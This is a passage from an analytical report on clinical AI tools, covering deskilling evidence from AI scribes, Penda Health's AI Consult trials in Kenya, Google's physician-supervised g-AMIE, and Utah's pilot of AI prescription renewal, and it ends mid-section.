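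*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (2026) is the closest to a direct test with scribes. At Yale, 104 first-year medical students wrote a note on a simulated patient. Forty-seven of them then saw an AI scribe's note on the same encounter and submitted a revised version. Reviewers who didn't know which note was which found little change in quality, including in the sections that show reasoning. But the students had done their reasoning before they saw the AI's note, and they used it only once, so the study provides little evidence about trainees who start from a draft every day.

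One result looks like the beginning of mis-skilling. The scribe's notes usually left the duration of symptoms out of the opening complaint, and students wrote fewer fully acceptable versions of that section after reading them (16 of 47, down from 21). This was the largest change among ten comparisons and could be due to chance. The study did not test whether the students repeated the omission in later notes.

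Evidence that people fail to learn comes mainly from outside medicine. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the task afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did particularly badly on questions about finding errors. Finding errors is the skill a trainee will most need in a career spent checking AI output. However, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also cites an experiment that found neither a later loss of skill nor lasting learning.

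AI can also teach. In a trial described in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with AI scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by experts and 38 for those who studied alone. Two studies of medical students reading X-rays, reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, had different results. Students who practised on 100 hip images with AI improved significantly more, while those who practised on 15 chest images did not. The amount of practice may not be the only reason for the difference, because the hip task was also simpler and the AI was better at it.

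How well someone performs with AI help is poor evidence of how much they have learned. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with ChatGPT named the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without it. The trial measured the ChatGPT group only on cases they solved with ChatGPT available, so it can't show whether they could have diagnosed the next patient alone.

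### A framework for trainees who use scribes

Raka and colleagues published their framework in October 2026. They argue that checking a scribe's draft is a skill in its own right, which medical schools should teach and test. It has four parts:

- **Error detection:** trainees correct drafts with planted omissions, inventions and mistakes.
- **Clinical reconciliation:** they revise drafts whose facts are right but whose emphasis misrepresents the reasoning in the visit.
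- **Independent generation:** they regularly write a full note without AI, and a teacher reviews it.
- **Trust calibration:** they decide when to use, edit or override a draft, and compare their confidence with the number of errors they caught.

All of this comes after trainees have learned to write notes themselves. Raka and colleagues don't specify when trainees reach that point, and they say that the framework still needs testing. They report that no study has measured whether trainees catch the errors in the notes they sign. In May 2026 they also looked at public material from 25 leading US medical schools and found no curriculum that explicitly addressed scribes.

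*Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* likewise proposes withholding scribes until trainees have shown they can document a visit independently. For family medicine, *Episode 64*, a newsletter by one of the designers of a readiness test, describes a rubric that sorts residents by whether they meet the standard yet. Both proposals address never-skilling. Practicing without AI later may not repair it, because the trainee has no earlier skill to revive.

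### Skills that may safely lapse

Doctors have lost skills to technology before without obvious harm. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, the technology could deal with many of those complications itself.

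van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a reply to the Polish study with the same title, make a related argument. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can turn their attention elsewhere, for instance to inspecting blind spots in the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities needed when the AI is missing or misleading.

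A missing tool matters less than one might think. Suppose AI raises detection by *g* percentage points when it is on, lowers it by *d* points when it is off, and is off for a share *u* of examinations. The overall change is

(1 − *u*)*g* − *ud*.

Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of randomised trials that found a gain of 8.1 points with AI. Combining this with the 6.0-point loss in their own study, and assuming the AI is off for 1% of examinations, gives an overall gain of about 8.0 points. They suspect that the trials overstate the benefit, because doctors in the comparison examinations may already have been deskilled. Subtracting the full 6.0 points from the 8.1-point gain to correct for this leaves an overall gain of about 2.0 points.

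Long outages pose a different problem. Lenharo describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade and, once it was gone, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. But in a clinic, a tool that is running and wrong is the greater danger, because the physician has no signal that her own skill is needed, whereas the surgeons in Chehade's example could see a complication when it occurred.

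A GP can therefore let some skills go more safely than others. Few patients would suffer if she forgot how to lay out a referral letter. She could also stop memorising dose tables if the software were reliable and a pharmacist could still spot a wrong dose. Not every doctor needs to keep the skill, as long as someone who sees the output has it. The ability to recognise that a proposed treatment doesn't suit a particular patient is less safe to lose, because the clinic relies on the physician for it.

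### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mori told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". The most common proposal is regular practice with the AI switched off, which van de Sande and colleagues recommend along with separate audits of performance with and without it. In the Polish study, doctors still did 47% of the examinations without AI after it was introduced, and detection was lowest in those examinations. If the fall in detection was real, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Practice may need feedback to be useful, as in the exercises that Raka and colleagues propose, but no one seems to have tested this in doctors.

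The AI could also give hints instead of answers. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students who used GPT-4 freely while practising maths scored 17% lower on later exams without it. A version that gave only hints removed the loss, though *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that it removed most of the loss rather than all of it. A medical equivalent might ask a trainee what else could explain the vomiting before it mentioned ketoacidosis.

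Doctors can also commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The Yale students worked in this order and their reasoning did not suffer, but no group saw the AI's note first, so the order may have made no difference. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it, and concluded that performance depended on how much they had kept thinking for themselves. The result may instead have arisen because people who were worse at the puzzles asked for more help.

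Attempting a diagnosis first also takes time. If a physician with 20 patients a day spent one minute per patient writing her own assessment before opening the draft, it would take her 20 minutes a day. Scribe users in the five-centre study saved less than that, 13 minutes of time in the record per eight hours. Doing it for every fifth patient would take four minutes, but nobody knows whether that is enough to keep the skill.

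## AI Consult in Kenya: software that checks the clinician

One proposed remedy for deskilling is to have doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. AI Consult, a tool used in clinics run by the Kenyan company Penda Health, follows that order. The clinician assesses the patient and types the notes, and a language model then checks the notes for mistakes. The clinician still makes the decision, so they have to judge whether each mistake the model flags is real.

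AI Consult's users are clinical officers, not physicians. They provide much of Kenya's primary care, hold a three-year diploma, and diagnose and prescribe on their own. They may have more to gain from a second opinion than a physician would, but less training to judge it with.

### How the signals work

Penda's first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, had a button that officers clicked when they wanted advice. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use of the button rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, but some officers used it only for cases they found difficult. An officer who is wrong but confident has no reason to click the button, so the second version runs automatically.

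Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the second version. The record has five key fields: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. When the officer leaves one of these fields, the system sends the model everything typed so far. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though they can leave the plan unchanged.

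Penda had considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable taking it back. Penda also made the model more lenient about gaps in the history to limit alert fatigue.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a useful alert. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital defect.

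The model could help because someone had recorded the heart rate. If an officer doesn't ask a woman on blood-pressure tablets whether she has fallen, the software can at most suggest that the officer ask.

### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Penda carried out the study with OpenAI, which makes the model and paid for the research. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

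From March onwards, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool, those with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (plausible range 7 to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7 to 18%) than those without it. They also made 32% fewer errors in history-taking and 10% fewer in choosing tests. Treatment errors were still very common. The paper's figures imply that the raters found them in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it.

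The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of physicians scored between 0.22 and 0.29. Since the raters didn't know who had AI, their disagreement is more likely to have obscured a real difference than to have created a false one. The raters also saw only the records, which is a bigger concern. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The large fall in history-taking errors may be partly due to fuller notes.

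At first, the clinicians largely ignored the red alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert still active, both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those whose software ran hidden in the background. The share started at 35 to 40% in both groups.

Penda then appointed champions in each clinic, coached individual clinicians, and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% afterwards. The study therefore measured the software together with a management campaign, and a clinic that only installed the software might see a much smaller reduction. Ranking clinicians on cleared alerts also gives them a reason to type whatever turns the signal off.

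The share of visits in which the software raised a red alert at the first check of any part of the record fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, but not in the other group. This counts against the fear of deskilling, because the clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the software pointed them out. They still had the tool, though, so the study can't show how they would have performed without it.

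### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether AI Consult improved patients' outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted a case as a treatment failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or came to harm, for instance through a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the officer was in.

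Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% without it (94 of 4,654). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77). The plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher (0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not establish a benefit.

Without adjustment, the odds ratio is about 1.08, which slightly favours the group without AI instead. This is probably because the trial randomised officers, whose patients were spread unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the AI group but 8.6% in the other group, while Pipeline supplied 2% and 13% respectively. If treatment fails more often at the clinics that supplied more of the AI group, the unadjusted comparison makes the AI look worse than it is.

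An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

Patients in each clinic do better with AI, but the combined rate is worse because most of the AI patients attend the clinic where failure is more common. Differences between individual officers can have the same effect.

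The adjusted figure is the better guide, although it depends on how well the statistical model captures these differences. Agweyu and colleagues also estimated the effect at each clinic, and 14 of the 16 estimates favoured AI. This is weaker support than it sounds, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The trial gave no sign that the tool was dangerous. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were hospitalized, and the reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the software. These numbers are too small to rule out a rare harm.

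### Better notes, but little change in prescribing

The panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the note. However, officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so text written by the AI may account for part of the improvement.

The trial found much less change in what the officers did. There was no clear difference in how often they used antibiotics correctly for fever, prescribed malaria drugs wrongly, diagnosed high blood pressure or started treating it. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but the one for new high blood pressure diagnoses covered more than 5,500 adults (4.7% with AI, 5.5% without). Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents per patient to run.

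Officers with AI identified fewer people as at risk of type 2 diabetes (50%, compared with 54% without AI). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the AI recognised some of these people as already having diabetes, which would move them out of the at-risk group. This is possible, but the gap amounts to more than 100 patients, and the trial reports almost the same number of diabetes diagnoses with AI (32) as without (33). The difference could also be due to chance, since the researchers compared many outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons. It probably mattered little to patients in the short term, because officers tested only about one in twenty of the people they identified as at risk.

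### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel examined 1,000 red alerts in detail and judged the advice in 918 of them (about 92%) to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. It then judged whether the officer had been justified in following the advice or not. The paper's flow diagram gives these counts:

| Officer's response | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
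| Followed partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Not followed | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 | 716 |

The panel therefore disagreed with 71.6% of the officers' decisions, and nearly all of these were cases of under-reliance. In 701 of the 716, the officer followed the advice only partly or not at all. At most 67 of the 701 involved advice that the panel did not consider safe and appropriate, because officers left only 67 such alerts wholly or partly unfollowed. In the other cases, which number at least 634 and make up 89% of the unjustified decisions, the officer had no good reason for not following sound advice fully. In most of them, the officer had followed part of it.

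Over-reliance was rarer, mainly because bad advice was rare. The panel rated 42 pieces of advice as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed 9 of these (21%), almost the same proportion as for sound advice (20%). But they rejected bad advice outright more often than sound advice, in 17 of 42 cases (40%) compared with 206 of 918 (22%), so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

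The panel worked from records, so it may have missed good reasons for refusing advice, such as a patient being unable to pay for a test. Officers using the first version told Obong’o and colleagues that it sometimes recommended medicines unavailable in Kenya or tests that their clinics rarely did. In the 2025 study, some officers wrote up a visit only after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the advice came too late. Time is also short. Njeri told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour. She said she finds about half of the recommendations helpful.

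In the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after the software issued red alerts recommending oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not determine whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of the first version, in which physicians examined 1,469 visits from 2024. Clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful advice at least partly, but only 22% of the beneficial advice. When the researchers rechecked the most serious cases, they found that the model had mostly failed to flag a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who changed nothing could then count as having adopted harmful advice, whereas adopting good advice usually took some work. The difference therefore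 doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians preferred bad advice.

The trial used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in May 2025, and more capable models are now available. A newer model might detect more mistakes. In the 2025 study, raters found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the software's last signal on treatment was green. But a newer model would not by itself solve the problem with the red alerts, because most of their advice was already good.

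### Why better decisions may not show up within 14 days

Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. If a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold, a reviewer will record an error, but the patient will probably be well within two weeks. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even meaningful improvements in reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly.

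The two Kenyan studies allow a rough estimate of how slightly. In the 2025 study, about 57% of visits without AI had a treatment error, and the tool prevented about 72 such errors per 1,000 visits. In the trial, treatment failed for about 2% of patients. Even if a treatment error caused every failure, only

0.02 ÷ 0.57 = 3.5%

of visits with an error would end in failure. Preventing 72 typical errors would then prevent

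72 × 0.035 = 2.5

failures per 1,000 patients. The researchers had designed their trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, or 10 per 1,000. The tool could do better than this estimate if it prevented the most dangerous errors, and the trial's own best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000. Either effect would be worth having for 4 cents a patient, but the trial was too small to confirm it. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

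An alert can help a patient only if the officer acts on it, so advice that officers don't follow reduces the effect further. The length of follow-up matters most for chronic disease. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes over years, which a phone call on day 14 can't measure. But the short follow-up doesn't explain why officers with AI were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure, since the trial could measure diagnoses on the day of the visit.

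Patient reports can also be a poor measure of care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they had got the medicine they felt they needed. If an officer follows good advice and withholds an antibiotic, the patient may therefore be dissatisfied and go to another clinic. A return visit to primary care with unresolved symptoms could count as treatment failure in the trial.

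The notes may also have improved more than the decisions did. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers wrote a plan for each of 660 patient visits and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient and, in most cases, compared the two plans without being told which was which.

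The health workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of cases, and nearly all said they trusted the advice. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. They also found that the revised plans left out slightly fewer medicines but included slightly more tests that were useless.

Academic physicians who had not met the patients also reviewed the plans for 59 of them. They found errors in fewer of the revised plans than the originals, a drop of about 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined these patients found a drop of less than 4 points, which could be due to chance. The 59 cases were not typical, because the researchers had chosen ones with large expected harm or a large change between plans. The academics may also have been right, since they had more training and gave more credit to better treatment of high blood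 pressure. But both Kenyan studies relied on reviewers who saw only the record, so the studies may have overstated how much the care itself improved.

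## Google's g-AMIE: AI takes the history and a physician approves the plan

In Penda's clinics, a clinician saw the patient and the software checked the clinician's notes. Google has tested the reverse, in which software interviews the patient and a physician checks its work. Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) holds typed consultations, and earlier versions told simulated patients what might be wrong with them. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a restricted version, g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), which applies review before action to a whole consultation. It can question patients but not advise them, and its proposals reach a patient only after a physician approves them.

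### From interview to approved message

Three AI agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model, divide the work. The dialogue agent interviews the patient about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history, and updates a summary of the case before each question. Once it has enough information for an initial list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions that could distinguish between them. It then gives the patient its summary to correct, takes any last questions, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.

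A guardrail agent checks every reply for medical advice before the patient sees it. After the interview, a third agent writes a note under the four headings that scribes commonly use. It first records what the patient reported and any measurements, then works out the assessment and plan from those sections and the transcript. Last, it drafts a message to the patient explaining the likely diagnoses and next steps in plain language.

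A physician opens the case later, edits the note and message, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Because the review is separate from the interview, no doctor has to be on standby. With Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, by contrast, a GP must rate every reply within 15 minutes.

### Enforcing the ban on advice

Vedadi and colleagues define individualised medical advice as a diagnosis, or a recommendation such as a test, drug or referral, tailored to the patient. If the guardrail agent finds such advice in the dialogue agent's reply, it rewrites the reply, up to three times. The researchers did not rely on instructing the dialogue agent to avoid advice, because worried patients ask what is wrong and a model tuned to be helpful may answer.

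People don't always agree on what counts as advice. Three medical students labelled 1,309 replies from 100 earlier AMIE consultations, and their agreement was 80%. The model behind the guardrail agent matched a standard based on the two students who agreed most in 96% of cases. At 13 replies per consultation, and if mistakes were independent, it would misjudge at least one reply in

1 − 0.96¹³ = 0.41,

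or about four in ten consultations. Some of these mistakes would be false alarms, which only cause needless rewording.

The ban can also delay urgent advice. In a consultation printed in the paper, an actor played a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain. Near the end she said, "you haven't asked about this", and reported vomit that looked like coffee grounds, a sign of possible bleeding in the gut. g-AMIE replied that this could be significant, but told her to wait for a doctor's instructions by email. The rules barred it from telling her when to go to hospital, because that would have been a management recommendation. The reviewing physician later added a warning to go to hospital if the vomiting returned. In a real clinic, if the physician had not opened the case until the next morning, the patient would have spent the night without that warning.

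### A review screen designed with physicians

Ten outpatient physicians helped design the screen, which Vedadi and colleagues call the clinician cockpit. In hour-long sessions, each described how they make decisions and then spent 20 minutes sketching an ideal layout. They wanted the four-part note, the full conversation and the ability to edit every section. The final screen shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right.

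A physician can use the transcript to check whether the patient said what the note reports and to find symptoms the note leaves out. In the evaluation, though, reviewers had no medical record beyond the consultation, so they could not compare the patient's answers with records of earlier visits.

In later interviews, seven physicians who had used the screen said they liked the familiar format but found editing mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and billing staff at once. The screen only let them send the message or request a follow-up, and they wanted more options, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance.

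### The 2025 evaluation

The evaluation used 60 invented cases. Only half involved conditions that British guidance expects a physician assistant to diagnose or manage independently. Actors played each case three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat many conditions, often under physician oversight.

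The comparison groups had 20 members each, who followed the same ban on giving advice and wrote their own notes and draft messages. Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individualised advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
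| Listed warning signs asked about | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Listed next steps included in the plan | 39% | 34% | 33% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Overall quality rated favourably after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |

Raters judged that g-AMIE had definitely given advice in none of its consultations, compared with 5% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 15% of those by physicians. Only one person rated each consultation, so the smaller differences mean little. g-AMIE also scored higher for taking the history and writing the note, except for the section on measurements and examination findings, which it often left empty. Its notes contained invented or misremembered details about as often as the clinicians' notes did.

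The same Gemini model that g-AMIE runs on scored the two rows on correct diagnoses and next steps, which could favour g-AMIE's phrasing. Physicians who rated the diagnoses separately also preferred g-AMIE's, so any such bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The score for next steps is more worrying, because even g-AMIE's plans included fewer than four in ten of the steps that the case writers listed. All three groups also failed to recommend more urgent care in several cases that needed it.

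The comparison is weak evidence of how well the clinicians perform in ordinary practice. Physicians learn to form a diagnosis while they ask questions and to discuss it with the patient, but in this study they had to type and withhold their opinion, without training in either. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, warn that the study probably underestimates clinicians' abilities significantly and does not show that g-AMIE is superior to them.

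### Whether the reviewers' edits helped

Reviewers considered their edits to the plan clinically significant in half of g-AMIE's cases, so they were not simply approving its plans. But the independent raters found that the edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split this uneven would occur about one time in twenty. Edits to the clinicians' cases tended to improve the diagnoses.

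g-AMIE's diagnoses started out better, so, as in the earlier algebra, reviewers had less to correct and more to spoil. They also often shortened its long notes, and some cuts may have lowered a rating without affecting anyone's care.

Reviewers' edits to the management plans tended to make g-AMIE's choice of tests worse and its follow-up arrangements better. Raters judged the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In most of the others, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately.

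I think these ratings understate the value of review. The most useful edit in the stomach-pain case was the warning about when to go to hospital, which could not improve a score for diagnosis. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that their measures did not directly capture some of what reviewers added, including safety warnings and corrections of invented details. They report that reviewers consistently corrected invented details, but the researchers did not plant errors and count how many the reviewers missed, so the study doesn't show how far automation bias affected them.

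### How long a review takes

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time that physicians had needed for a whole typed consultation in an earlier AMIE study. Reviews of the clinicians' cases were slightly quicker, probably because their notes were shorter.

The real saving would be smaller, since reviewers asked for a follow-up consultation in 4 of the 60 cases. If each follow-up takes as long as an ordinary consultation, the average physician time per case, as a share of one consultation, is

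0.60 + 4/60 = 0.67.

That saves physicians a third of the time a typed consultation takes. If they can hold the same consultation aloud in two-thirds of the time, the saving disappears. The comparison also draws on two separate studies, with different physicians and cases. A clinic could speed up reviews by asking physicians to edit less, but the study doesn't show which edits they could safely skip.

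### How physicians supervise other clinicians

Vedadi and colleagues modelled g-AMIE on the way physicians oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In the United States, the rules for this oversight vary by state and role. Some of these clinicians practise independently, within a narrower scope than a physician's. Others work under a written agreement with a physician, who may audit their charts or prescriptions. Still others work under the direct supervision of a physician, who delegates particular tasks and follows them more closely.

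The paper places g-AMIE nearest to the written agreement, but g-AMIE has less freedom than a nurse practitioner working under one. The nurse practitioner can usually tell a patient what is wrong and start treatment, and the physician may look at a sample of charts afterwards. With g-AMIE, a physician has to approve every diagnosis and plan first. The closest human parallel is a rule that a physician must co-sign certain prescriptions, tests or referrals.

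Shared training makes it easier for a physician to supervise another clinician. A physician knows roughly what a nurse practitioner has learned, and over months of working together finds out which problems she handles well and when she tends to be unsure. In the evaluation, the confidence of nurse practitioners and physician assistants matched the quality of their work fairly well, though the early-career physicians were overconfident. In a later study with real patients, AMIE's confidence rose during the conversation whether or not the diagnosis was right, so it was no guide to accuracy.

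A supervised nurse practitioner is also accountable for her own work. A professional board can discipline her or revoke her licence, so she has reason to call the physician when a case worries her. g-AMIE is not licensed, and its design leaves the reviewing physician accountable for the decision.

The biggest difference from supervising a nurse practitioner is that nobody in g-AMIE's arrangement has seen the patient. A physician reviewing a nurse practitioner's case can ask her whether the patient looked ill or had a tender abdomen, but g-AMIE can report only what the patient typed. A reviewer who thinks of another question has to request a follow-up consultation, which uses up the time the arrangement was meant to save.

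### What typed consultations with actors cannot show

An actor's script has a known diagnosis and enough information to reach it, whereas real patients forget which medicines they take, describe symptoms vaguely, or come about one problem and then raise another. An actor also can't get worse while waiting for the physician's message, so the evaluation could not measure harm from delay or from a wrong plan.

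Every case also had a condition to find, whereas many primary care patients have no identifiable disease. A system that recommends thorough testing will do well on cases with a condition to find, but in a clinic it might send many healthy people for scans. Typed conversation also hides breathlessness, a limp or a frightened tone of voice.

Later versions of AMIE address some of these limits. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, published in 2026, reports that AMIE's plans were no worse than physicians' over several simulated visits. In August 2026, Google described a video version that picks up visual and spoken cues and guides patients through a virtual examination, though it has still been tested only with actors.

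### Studies with real patients

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested AMIE with real patients at a Boston primary care practice between April and November 2025 (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, which they were to discuss at an urgent appointment within five days. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it.

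Of 114 patients who started, 100 completed the chat and 98 went on to their appointment. Two had to drop out because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy or a mental health problem, which the study excluded, instead of the complaint they had booked for. The supervisors never had to stop a chat for safety, though with 100 chats the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. They stepped in to clarify or correct something in three chats. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), covering the version published in *The Lancet* in October, reports up to six such chats.

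AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one in 88 of the 98 cases, and its first choice matched in 55. In 52 cases no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, and the clinician who made it might have read AMIE's list beforehand, so the list could have influenced some of the diagnoses it was judged against. Accuracy was still high in the cases where a test had confirmed the diagnosis.

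Raters who didn't know who had written each plan found AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective. The comparison was uneven because the clinicians had AMIE's transcript and could also examine the patient and read the medical record. The result still supports the concern that AMIE orders too much when it has too little information. Patients also trusted AMIE less than actors had in earlier studies, and fewer than half felt it was honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential.

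In Boston, clinicians reported in 16 of 60 completed surveys that they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. This did little harm, because they could still ask the patient what was wrong. Under g-AMIE's design, the physician learns about the case only by reading.

The Boston study does not test that design, because AMIE's management plans went only to the researchers and every patient saw a clinician before any treatment. A physician supervised each chat live, which took physician time on top of the appointment.

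A randomised trial in China offers better evidence that an AI interview can save time when the physician still sees the patient. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review, describes the trial, in which a chatbot called PreA questioned patients before specialist visits and gave the specialist a report with suggested diagnoses and tests. Among the 2,069 patients analysed, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes without it. Patients who used PreA also found it easier to communicate with the physician. These specialist visits were very short, so the time saving may not carry over to primary care.

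A controlled trial of AMIE with real patients is under way. Schaekermann and Chen announced it in February 2026 in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. The trial, run with the US health-care provider Included Health, will compare AI in virtual care with standard practice. In August, Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* described it as ongoing.

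## Utah's trial of prescription renewal by AI

Google's g-AMIE cannot send a patient a diagnosis or plan until a physician approves it. In Utah, an AI service from the New York company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions under the same rule, but its agreement with the state phases out this prior approval. Once the service has handled enough patients, it is to send renewals to the pharmacy before a physician reviews them, and later to send most of them without any physician review.

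### What the state allowed

Utah normally leaves prescribing to licensed clinicians. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such a rule for one company for a limited time, mainly to gather evidence on whether the rule should change.

The terms for Doctronic are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Despite the word "draft", all parties had signed it by 24 October 2025. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reports that renewals began that December, and the state announced the programme in January 2026. The agreement ran for 12 months and could be extended once, by up to 12 more. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) described the service as available in November 2026, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

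The agreement lists 192 drugs, though later counts put the number at 190 or 191. They include contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. The AI can renew only drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and it can't change the dose. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) lists painkillers, injectables and drugs for attention deficit disorder among the exclusions. The agreement covers ibuprofen and naproxen, so "painkillers" presumably means opioids and other controlled drugs. A renewal costs the patient $4, compared with $39 for a video visit with one of Doctronic's physicians.

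### One renewal, from request to pharmacy

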